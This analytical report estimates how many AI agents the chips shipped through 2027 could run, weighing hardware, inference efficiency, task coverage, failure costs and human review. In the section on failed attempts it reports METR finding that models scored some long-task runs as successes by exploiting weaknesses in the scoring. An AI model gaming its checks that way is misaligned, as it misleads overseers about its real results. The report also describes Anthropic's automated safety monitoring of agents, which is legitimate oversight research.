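The hardware could support 33 to 171 million agents if every chip ran agents and none were set aside for training. Li and Bye use the 20% share only in their revenue estimate. They also warn that slow data centre construction could delay when the chips start running.

If installation takes three months and sales grow 2.5× a year, about a fifth of the chips shipped by the end of 2027 won't be running yet. If companies also use half of the running chips for research and training, as OpenAI does, the number of agents falls by 60%:

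| Chips that run agents | Agents at once | Full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All chips shipped | 33–171 million | 140–720 million |
| All chips installed | 26–136 million | 110–570 million |
| Half of the chips installed | 13–68 million | 55–285 million |
| 20% of all chips shipped | 7–34 million | 28–144 million |

The upper end of even the bottom row exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, a figure Li and Bye give for comparison. If every chip ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, the total would be about 8 billion full-time equivalents.

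All the full-time equivalents assume that agents work around the clock. An agent that waits overnight for someone to approve its work supplies fewer hours, although the operator can run another agent in its place. If people assigned and checked work only during a 40-hour week, and the chips sat idle the rest of the time, 33 to 171 million agents would supply only as many hours as the same number of full-time employees.

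### AI 2027's million copies

Dean's forecast narrows the world's hardware down to one company's AI researchers in three steps:

1. The world has 100 million H100e by the end of 2027.
2. The leading company uses 15% to 20% of them, or an average of about 15 million H100e over the last quarter.
3. It spends 6% of that, roughly 1 million H100e, on running AI researchers.

The other 94% goes to experiments (35%), generating training data (22%), training (20%), serving customers (13%) and monitoring the AIs (4%). Dean keeps the researchers' share small because he expects that by then research labour will be abundant and computing power for experiments scarce. He calls these shares a best guess and his figures for total hardware uncertain but informed.

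Dean uses memory bandwidth instead of FLOP/s to estimate how many copies 1 million H100e can run. He imagines a specialised inference chip that the company designs for itself in 2027 with help from AI. The chip has 60 times the area of an H100, 100 times its FLOP/s and 200 times its memory bandwidth (720 terabytes a second). It holds 17.8 terabytes of HBM and costs $600,000. Its memory and bandwidth are similar to those of a rack of 72 GB300s, but it has more than twice as much bandwidth per FLOP/s.

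In early 2027, Dean's researchers run on a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at half a byte each. This leaves about 11 terabytes of each chip's memory for the agents' KV caches, enough for 440 agents with 20,000 tokens of context each. To write one token for every agent, the chip must read all 16 terabytes. It can read 720 terabytes a second, so each agent gets 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second.

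Dean also works out the fastest reasonable arrangement, in which ten chips share one copy of the weights and serve only ten agents:

| Use of 1,000 inference chips | Copies | Tokens/s for each copy | Total tokens/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many copies as fit | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Ten copies for every ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

He expects the company to choose something in between. His figures for early 2027 are 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second each on 4,000 chips. We get the same speed if every four chips share one copy of the weights and serve 300 agents. The four chips then read 12.5 terabytes for each round of tokens, and at 2,880 terabytes a second they complete about 230 rounds a second.

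Two of Dean's assumptions about memory roughly offset each other. He assumes each agent has only 20,000 tokens of context, compared with 262,000 in the workload behind Epoch AI's performance index. But he also assumes each agent uses 25 gigabytes of cache, nearly three times as much as an agent on Kimi K2.6 uses for 262,000 tokens.

Dean's speeds also assume that the chips reach their full memory bandwidth. Epoch AI found that real racks reach 30% of it, which would cut the output by more than two thirds. But Dean also leaves out speculative decoding, which would recover most of that loss.

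### How many workers is that?

Dean's million copies, each running at 50 times human speed, equal 50 million human-speed workers by his own measure. He takes 50 times human speed to be 500 words a second, which implies that a human thinks at 10 words a second. The usual assumption is 10 tokens a second, or about 7.5 words, which would raise the total to 67 million.

His detailed table gives lower figures for the last quarter of 2027, with 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. That is equivalent to about 26 million copies at a human speed of 10 tokens a second. The table seems to show quarterly averages, while the figure of a million copies is for the end of the year. That may explain part of the difference, but it could explain all of it only if the company made very rapid progress within a few weeks.

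In the forecast, software progress shrinks the model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while raising its ability from that of a median human researcher to that of what Dean calls a "vastly superintelligent researcher".

The smaller size doesn't add much to the number of workers. When a group of six inference chips serves 360 agents, the agents' caches take up 9 terabytes. Adding 1 terabyte of weights for the smaller model gives 4,320 ÷ 10 = 432 tokens a second, close to Dean's figure. The larger model's 5 terabytes of weights would reduce the speed to about 310. Shrinking the model to a fifth of its size makes each copy only about 40% faster, because most of what the chips read is cache.

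The count depends much more on the assumption that each token is worth at least as much as a token of a researcher's thought. In the last quarter, Dean's copies write about 930 billion tokens an hour. If they needed as many tokens as GPT-5 does on METR's software tasks, they would do the work of 1 to 9 million people, rather than the 26 million estimated from thinking speed.

That assumption depends in turn on how much the AI researchers speed up AI research. Dean expects a fourfold speedup in early 2027 and a 2,000-fold speedup by the end of the year, and this research makes the model better and cheaper to run. If the first copies are less useful than he expects, later ones will be less capable and need more hardware. He expects AI to become a "superhuman coder" in the first quarter of 2027. In October 2026, Stewart reported that frontier models could not yet automate AI research, as measured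 by Epoch AI's new InnovationEval benchmark.

### The hardware forecast so far

Dean's hardware forecast has been close so far, though slightly too low. He and Epoch AI define an H100-equivalent in almost the same way, but Dean leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's speed, such as the H20.

| End of year | AI 2027, H100e | Estimate from Epoch AI's data, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
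| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50 million, if the stock grows 2.5× |
| 2027 | 100 million | 125 million, if it grows 2.5× again |

Dean's estimate for 2023 was too high partly because he overestimated the computing capacity of Google's chips. He thought Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H100e that year and that this was about 60% of the market, with Google's TPUs making up most of the rest. The sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* shows 1.1 million for Nvidia but only about 190,000 for Google. Epoch AI's total also leaves out chips sold before 2022.

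He then underestimated growth, expecting 2.25× a year when the stock roughly tripled in 2025. His forecast of 18 million for the end of 2025 looked too high only against Epoch AI's first total, which was incomplete. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that total in January 2026.

His forecast for the leading company was even closer. He expected it to have 9% of the world's computing power from July 2025 to February 2026, or about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. To reach 15 million by the end of 2027, OpenAI's computing power would have to grow about 2.9× a year. Its computing power grew more than fourfold in 2025, and its spending on computing was still growing 3× a year in late 2026.

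None of this tests the rest of the forecast, since the specialised inference chips and the superhuman researchers are both due in 2027.

### Comparing the two projections

Epoch AI's estimate implies 33 to 40 million GB300-equivalents. Measured by arithmetic speed, that is about 80 to 100 million H100-equivalents, close to Dean's 100 million. So hardware explains little of the difference in the number of workers.

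To compare the results, we assume Epoch AI's agents run at 30 tokens a second, the slowest level in AA-AgentPerf. Each agent then equals three people thinking at 10 tokens a second, so the 33 to 171 million frontier agents equal about 100 to 510 million people.

AI 2027's result looks smaller only because it covers about 1% of the world's chips. If all 100 million H100e ran AI researchers as efficiently, they would do the work of 2.6 to 6.7 billion people, at least five times Epoch AI's figure for frontier agents. That range includes the 5.7 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dean in effect expects the best model of late 2027 to need about as little computing power per worker as an open model like DeepSeek V4 Pro does now. Part of that efficiency comes from the extra memory bandwidth of his specialised chips, and the rest from smaller models and lower memory use.

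| | Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI 2027, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World hardware | About 80–100 million H100e, inferred from the number of agents | 100 million H100e |
| Share running these agents | All chips made with HBM shipped in 2025–2027 | 6% of one company's chips, about 1% of the world's |
| Model | Frontier models of 2026 | A superintelligent model with 2 trillion parameters |
| Speed of each copy | 30 tokens/s (assumed) | 430–667 tokens/s |
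| Copies at once | 33–171 million | 600,000 to 1 million |
| Human-speed equivalents, at 10 tokens/s | 100–510 million | 26–67 million |
| Human-speed equivalents if every chip ran agents | 100–510 million | 2.6–6.7 billion |

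## How far does inference efficiency move the estimates?

Inference efficiency is how much output of a given quality people get from the same chips. Whether the best model of late 2027 could run on as little computing power as AI 2027 assumes depends on how fast that efficiency improves. The best estimate is that better software triples it each year, so the same chips could run three times as many workers of the same ability a year later. Prices have fallen faster, by as much as 13× a year, but cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain part of that. The most capable models have also been using more computing power per task, so the number of workers the same chips could run with those models may not have grown at all.

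### Where the gains come from

When we count tokens, the formula for the number of workers is:

workers = chip stock × share used for inference × peak FLOP/s × utilization ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per worker)

Developers can reduce the number of active parameters by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), or by using a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Models that use all their parameters for every token stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%, and most of the best-value models with lower error rates were mixtures of experts. Those models also tended to be newer, so their design may not be the only reason for the lower error rates.

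The progress of small models gives some idea of the size of this gain. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. At half a byte per parameter, a card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of at most 64 billion parameters, so a model of that size or smaller can now do what was new at the frontier a year ago. We can't convert this into an exact factor, because developers don't publish the sizes of their frontier models.

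Lower numerical precision raises peak FLOP/s and shrinks the weights, leaving more memory for agents' text. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, an older post on the Alignment Forum, points out that precision matters less when running a model than when training it. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could raise peak speed fourfold, but precision can't be halved many more times after that. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI already assumes 4-bit numbers on the chips that support them, so adding this gain to that estimate would count it twice.

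Better serving software raises utilization. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that rewriting the low-level programs that run on the company's chips cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, which is equivalent to 25% more output for the same money. Better speculative decoding added more than 15%. If the two gains multiply, the same hardware produces about 44% more text. These are OpenAI's own figures. The company also says that improvements in distributing requests among chips cut costs dramatically, but it gives no figure for them.

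Caching raises utilization too, because chips that don't reprocess old text can use more of their arithmetic to write new text. In the coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached tokens made up 90% to 94% of all tokens but only 27% to 38% of the cost. The paper used prices for the open model Kimi K3, at which a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new input token. Without caching, the same runs would have cost 3.4 to 4.4 times as much.

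A chip stock measured in H100-equivalents already accounts for the faster arithmetic of newer chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 and about 37 times the performance per dollar, which over nine years is growth of about 1.8× and 1.5× a year. H100-equivalents leave out gains in memory, however, which is why Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index.

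A model can also do the same task with fewer tokens. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* calls this token efficiency and compares the tokens a model uses for reasoning with the length of its solution. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task, though it doesn't say how many tokens this saves.

Prices give a rough measure of inference efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) claims that Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, matches the frontier models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. Luna's output tokens cost $1.20 per million, or 12% of GPT-5's $10. If GPT-5 was one of those frontier models, Luna uses about half as many tokens per task as GPT-5.

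The way an agent is set up can easily cancel a saving of that size. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions about data. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost of a task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. Condensing an agent's memory multiplied the cost by 1.2 to 1.8, although it might be expected to save tokens.

### How fast prices are falling

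Few developers publish measurements of efficiency, so most studies use prices. In *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI find that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. They use five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles, and track the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the cost depends on the number of tokens the model uses as well as the price per token.

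Their most striking example is a 725-fold fall in the cost per question on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, cost about $0.30 per question, and in July 2026 Luna got the same score for $0.0004. At Luna's price, $0.0004 pays for at most about 330 tokens of output, so Luna must have answered with very little reasoning. This example is far from typical, since a price falling 13× a year would drop only about 47-fold in 18 months.

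The cost of an ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter on average, compared with 32% two years later. If each rate lasted a whole year, the first would cut the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. These figures compare newer abilities with older ones, so they don't show that the overall trend has slowed, although Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests that the slower rate could mean AI progress is slowing.

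Gundlach and colleagues studied a shorter period, April 2024 to November 2025, and found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also tried to separate the effects of competition, hardware and algorithms. Any company can run an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They therefore estimated the effect of competition by comparing the fall in open models' prices with the fall for all models. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the rest to better algorithms, in which they include better training data and smaller models. The figures below are for the best-value models on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems.

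| Improvement per year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Fall in price, open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Competition (all models ÷ open models) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Total prices fell at very different rates on the two benchmarks, but the estimates for algorithms are nearly the same. This agreement is encouraging, although both estimates are uncertain, with 90% intervals that together run from about 1.4× to 8×.

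This figure of roughly 3× a year is the best one for counting workers, because the chip stock already accounts for better hardware, and a company that accepts a lower profit doesn't get more work out of its chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new chips grows 2.5× a year. Once the whole stock grew at that rate, the two trends together would multiply the number of workers of a fixed ability by about 7.5 each year. Using 13× instead of 3× would make the count 19 times too high after two years.

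Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall, using more than 21,000 listed prices. Zhu estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores, then calculated how the price per token changed at a given level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4). The listed prices of existing models fell only 7% a year. Most of the improvement came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they surpassed. In the first seven months of 2026, the price at a given level of capability didn't fall.

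One reason for the difference is that Zhu includes every benchmarked model on sale, while the other two studies mainly follow the best value at each moment. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models, they also found a slower fall in price, only 1.2× a year on GPQA Diamond. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the cheapest models above a given capability in Zhu's data became only 1.6× to 2.3× cheaper a year. Zhu also measures the price per token, so a new model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer doesn't look cheaper.

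The price of a completed task would be more useful for counting workers, but Zhu's data can't establish whether it fell. One version of the index rises by 36% a year, another more than doubles, and a third falls by 38%, but all three are consistent with no change. The main problem is that each model's token use per task was measured only once, in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply that measurement to earlier months. Zhu therefore withdrew the first version's result about the price per task in the revised paper. The revised paper also covers too few of the models in Emberson and Roodman's study to test their 13× estimate.

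### Why a lower price may not mean more workers

On 30 July 2026, three weeks after releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Using price to measure efficiency would have raised the estimated number of Luna workers fivefold that day, but the two serving gains for which OpenAI gives figures explain a factor of only about 1.4. Other improvements may account for some of the rest. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower margin in response to growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models, which Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions.

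Profit margins could also explain why prices fall so fast at first, because the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until its competitors catch up. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman consider this plausible, though Pplware says they didn't test it. If it is right, the number of workers the chips could run grows more slowly than the falling price of a new ability suggests.

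Changes in hardware prices can make efficiency gains look larger or smaller than they are. Most spending on AI chips goes to Nvidia, whose high margins make its chips worse value than some that other companies design for themselves. If Nvidia lowered its prices, tokens could become cheaper without any chip serving more agents. Tom's Hardware reports that energy and hardware became much more expensive in 2026, which would have hidden some efficiency gains.

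The estimates also depend on the benchmark. Emberson and Roodman found that costs fell 50% to 52% a quarter on mathematics (16× to 19× a year) but only 39% to 43% on games (7× to 9× a year). Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, so that a cheap model scores well without being equally good at real work. Prices fell more slowly on the tests that Epoch AI had randomized to prevent this. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data, the estimated fall slowed from 1.7× to 1.4× a year.

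The evidence is weakest for the kind of work agents do most. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that prices fell 4.7-fold a year, based on only 13 best-value models and prices. Their 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%.

Even an accurate price per token can be misleading, because models may use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* reports that Luna, at its highest effort setting, matched GPT-5.4's score on an intelligence index four months later, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. If Luna needed three times as many tokens, the same work would cost about a quarter as much. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* recommends dividing the full cost, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking, by the number of tasks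 completed successfully.

### The best models cost more to run

All these gains are for a fixed level of performance. At the frontier, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best result becomes ten times more expensive.

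Since hardware was also getting about 1.4× cheaper each year, the computation for a record-setting run must have grown roughly 4× to 26× a year, faster than its cost (assuming steady profit margins). The world's chip stock only tripled in 2025, which suggests that the number of such runs the chips could do at once fell by 30% to nearly 90% a year.

This calculation is very rough because it uses only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. It also doesn't necessarily mean that the number of workers fell, since a model that needs more computation may be able to do a task that takes a person much longer. But it does show that efficiency can improve quickly without increasing the number of frontier workers.

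Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the first human-level models will have less impact if developers improve AI mainly by using more computation each time it runs. The reason, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, is that each copy would need more computing power, so a developer could run fewer copies at once.

Suppose a developer's chips could run 1 million copies of a model. If the developer makes the model human-level by having it do 100 times as much reasoning, those chips could run only 10,000 copies. If the developer instead uses 100 times as much training compute and follows the Chinchilla rule, its larger stock of chips could run 10 million copies.

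Ord's argument is weaker if developers use the extra computation during training. They can let a model reason at length, then train it on the results so that it does better with less reasoning. Each copy of the improved model might then need no more computation to run than a copy of the original.

The evidence since 2025 is mixed. About half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending on inference, as Ord's argument would predict, but most of the improvement on AIME and SWE-bench Verified did not. The best models improved only 14% faster on AIME and 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified than models did after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cost. The researchers suggest that newer training methods improved math and coding skills without making models more expensive to run.

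The gap between expensive and cheap models is still wide. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026, and at most $0.055 with the Chinese model GLM. Astra cost more than 150 times as much, though the two companies' profit margins may account for part of the difference.

Ord has since argued that training models by trial and error improves them mainly by making them think for longer. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI responded in February 2026 with data on the cost of running models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to a summary in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), he found that the cost of a given result soon falls. Newer models have also improved at the same price. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) finds that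 all three GPT-5.6 models offered better combinations of score and cost than GPT-5.5.

The shortage of copies that Ord predicts is therefore likely to be temporary for any particular ability. If reaching human level made a model need 100 times as much compute to run, software progress would offset the increase in about four years at 3× a year, or in less than two years at 13×. By then, though, the best models would probably be using more compute to do harder work.

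### Which input matters most?

We can compare the effect of efficiency with that of the other uncertainties by varying the inputs to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI one at a time. We start with 1.1 million H100e, with 44% used for inference and 12% utilization. The model has 120 billion active parameters, and an hour of human work takes 170,000 tokens. Each value except the inference share is near the middle of its range. Together, these values give about 30 million workers, each working eight hours a day. This is higher than Epoch AI's 7 million, mostly because these values imply that OpenAI produces 41 trillion tokens a day instead of 19 trillion.

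| Input | Range | Workers | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per hour of work | 30,000 to 1 million | 170 million to 5 million | 33 |
| Active parameters | 50 to 300 billion | 73 million to 12 million | 6 |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 13 million to 76 million | 6 |
| OpenAI's chip stock | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100e | 22 million to 39 million | 1.75 |

The number of tokens per hour of work matters most. If the errors in the four inputs are unrelated, it accounts for about two thirds of the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, and the chip stock accounts for less than 2%. Some of the range in tokens per hour comes from how we define a worker, because the low end of 30,000 is the speed of human thought and the rest of the range comes from METR's software tasks. But even METR's range of 100,000 to 1 million changes the result by a factor of 10, more than any other input does.

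A factor of 33 equals a little over three years of software progress at 3× a year. The uncertainty about OpenAI's chips equals only about seven months of growth at 2.5× a year. Better data on how many tokens a job takes would therefore improve the estimate much more than a more accurate chip count.

OpenAI could run about 600,000 workers if every input were at its least favourable value, and 1.3 billion, about 2,100 times as many, if every input were at its most favourable. Using every chip for inference would multiply either figure by 2.3.

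The calculation probably overstates how many coding agents OpenAI could run, because it counts only the tokens a model writes. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, writing tokens accounted for about half of the cost, and reading them accounted for the rest. If those prices reflect hardware use, OpenAI could run only about half as many coding agents as calculated.

The brain method has a wider range because Carlsmith's estimates for the brain alone span a factor of 10,000. The 10²⁵ FLOP that OpenAI's chips perform each day could therefore run between about 1,200 and 12 million workers. Software progress of 3× a year would take more than eight years to change the count by as much.

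Smaller models and shorter reasoning don't change this result, because the brain method has no terms for active parameters or tokens. Software progress affects it only if the modeller adds a separate multiplier. Carlsmith's figures already assume suitable software, so the modeller has to guess how far today's software is from that standard before estimating how much a year of progress would help.

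## Does a counted AI worker replace a person?

A counted AI worker usually doesn't replace a person. The count measures how much work the chips could do on tasks that AI can already handle. Most jobs also include tasks that AI can't handle, and agents sometimes fail even at the tasks they can, so people have to check the results. And a million agents can do a million people's worth of research only if someone can divide the research into a million useful pieces.

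### How much of a job can agents do?

Suppose agents can do 60% of the hours in a job and only people can do the other 40%. An employer with ten staff could get the same work done with four, but no fewer, however many agents its chips could run. If all ten stayed and spent all their time on the part only people can do, they could complete as much work as 25 people did before, with agents doing 15 people's worth. This limits how many AI workers each person can use:

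AI workers per person = share agents can do ÷ share only people can do

| Share of the job agents can do | AI workers per person | AI workers that 100 million people could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 100 million |
| 60% | 1.5 | 150 million |
| 90% | 9 | 900 million |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 billion |

The AI chips shipped through 2027 could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If AI could do 60% of knowledge work, America's 100 million knowledge workers could use the equivalent of little more than 140 million of those employees. At 90%, they could use the equivalent of all 700 million, but only if there were demand for nearly eight times as much knowledge work.

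Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part sets the pace. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint.

Nobody has good figures for the share of whole jobs that agents can do. The nearest measure is in Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026, which weights each task in an occupation by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. On this measure, Claude can do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, so a job made up of week-long projects would score much lower than one of short requests.

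Benchmarks probably overstate coverage. Some test models on realistic office tasks, but Epoch AI concluded in February 2026 that these tasks are too self-contained for high scores to indicate full automation. An employee often has to find out what the task is, who has the information and whether the result is still wanted.

Coverage may also grow unevenly. Epoch AI finds that progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. AI may not have improved as fast at work that is harder to check. Even in programming, Anthropic finds that agents don't replace a user's knowledge of the subject, because they do more good work for users who understand the problem.

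Current use of agents fits this pattern. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take with tools through Anthropic's public API, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Low use in other industries doesn't prove that agents can't do the work, since companies may be slow to adopt them. Some replacement is already happening outside software. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor, though taking over such tasks falls far short of taking over the coworker's whole job.

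### What failed attempts cost

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and its failures are obvious, the operator can run it again. A success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and so 1/*p* times as much compute as a single attempt. At a 50% success rate, 100 million AI workers would complete as much work as 50 million that never failed.

This assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest, running it again is useless, because the failures are tasks it can't do, which is a problem of coverage.

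In METR's measurements, AI models are much less reliable on longer tasks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that for the best public models of early 2026, METR put the horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. METR judged that the companies' internal models could probably manage at least 16 hours at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%. To raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, an operator therefore has to give the public models tasks about an eighth as long, and someone has to divide the work into those shorter tasks.

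Unnoticed failures cost much more than obvious ones. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If failures are obvious, each success costs $12.50 on average. If failures look like successes, a person has to check every attempt, and at $50 a check each success costs $75 on average. Skipping the checks leaves one result in five wrong. If each wrong result does $1,000 of damage, that adds an average of $200 per result, 20 times the cost of the attempt.

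In a long task, a mistake that nobody notices can also ruin all the work that follows it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and each mistake makes the final result useless unless the agent redoes that step immediately. The table shows the average number of steps it must carry out to finish one task correctly:

| Steps in the task | Mistakes noticed immediately | Mistakes noticed only at the end |
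| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.5 | 17 |
| 50 | 53 | 650 |

For the 50-step task, late detection reduces the number of useful workers by a factor of 12, although the agent is equally accurate in both cases.

Even professional testers can miss failures at first. When METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes illegitimate, often because the model had exploited a weakness in the scoring. If a model appears to succeed on half of such tasks, its true success rate would be at most 42%. The share of false successes could be higher in ordinary work, where nobody has prepared a scoring program.

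### When reviewers run out before chips

Checking takes people's time, which more chips don't supply. The number of agents that one person can oversee is:

agents per reviewer = 60 ÷ minutes of review per agent-hour

If each agent-hour needs six minutes of review, one person who only reviews can oversee ten agents. A company with 1,000 reviewers and enough chips for 50,000 agents can use only 10,000 of them at a time. Buying more chips wouldn't help, but cutting the review to three minutes would double the number of agents it could use.

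The ratio of ten to one also lasts only while the reviewer is at work. An agent that runs all week needs 16.8 hours of review, so a full-time reviewer can cover only 2.4 such agents. We can apply this to the 33 to 171 million agents that the chips shipped through 2027 could run:

| Review per agent-hour | Agents per reviewer on duty | Full-time reviewers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 69–359 million |
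| 6 minutes | 10 | 14–72 million |
| 1 minute | 60 | 2–12 million |

At six minutes, the top of the range would occupy nearly three quarters of America's knowledge workers.

Faster agents make the shortage worse if review time rises in proportion to the work they do. An agent that works three times as fast as a person would need 18 minutes of review per hour instead of six. Each of AI 2027's copies, at 50 times human speed, would need five people reviewing its work continuously. A fleet like that would be practical only if AI did nearly all the reviewing.

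Agents seem to need people less often than they did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that, in its longest runs, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. But longer runs don't necessarily reduce total review time, since the person may have more to read at the end.

Anthropic's safety monitoring shows how far automation can reduce the human work in some kinds of oversight. An automatic monitor screens every action by agents on the company's main internal platform before they carry it out. A second system checks activity afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and only about 50 of those reach a person. This system looks for dangerous behaviour, though, and a safe transcript can still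 contain faulty code. An AI that checks for errors may also miss the ones it would have made itself.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about their own agents

The best information about large fleets in use comes from the companies that run them, but these companies are measuring themselves and have an interest in showing progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

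If each agent-hour needed six minutes of review, reviewing 3.1 agent-workdays would take about two and a half hours of each researcher's day. OpenAI doesn't say how long its researchers spend on review, but it reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A success rate alone wouldn't measure the human work that went into these tasks.

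The agents can also be expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. The engineer in METR's cost comparison would earn about $1,150 for an eight-hour day. Running models costs OpenAI less than it charges, but an outside customer with equally heavy use would need the agents to do several people's work to justify the price.

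Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If that was the average around the clock, the agents worked as many hours as 126,000 full-time employees. Reviewing each agent-hour for six minutes would take 12,600 full-time reviewers, more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates the leading laboratories employ, so Anthropic's staff must spend much less than six minutes on each agent-hour.

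Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

### Do more AI researchers mean faster research?

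A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least double its output, because it can do the same things twice. Research is different because discovering the same thing twice is hardly better than discovering it once. Economists usually allow for this by assuming that each doubling of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by the same factor, which is less than two.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't hold without limit. He adds a ceiling:

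effective research inputs = the smaller of raw research inputs and parallelization technology

Raw inputs include researchers, human or AI, and their equipment. Parallelization technology is whatever lets researchers divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as Anthropic's software for running agents in teams.

Suppose each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by 20%, and AI workers expand a field from 30,000 researchers to 3 million. Under the usual assumption that every doubling gives the same gain, progress becomes 3.4 times as fast. If current tools can coordinate only 300,000 researchers, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast, and the other 2.7 million add nothing until the tools improve.

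Trammell gives two reasons for expecting a ceiling in AI research. The first is that experiments have "serial depth", meaning some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten the sequence of steps within each one. The second is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and divide themselves sensibly among promising ideas.

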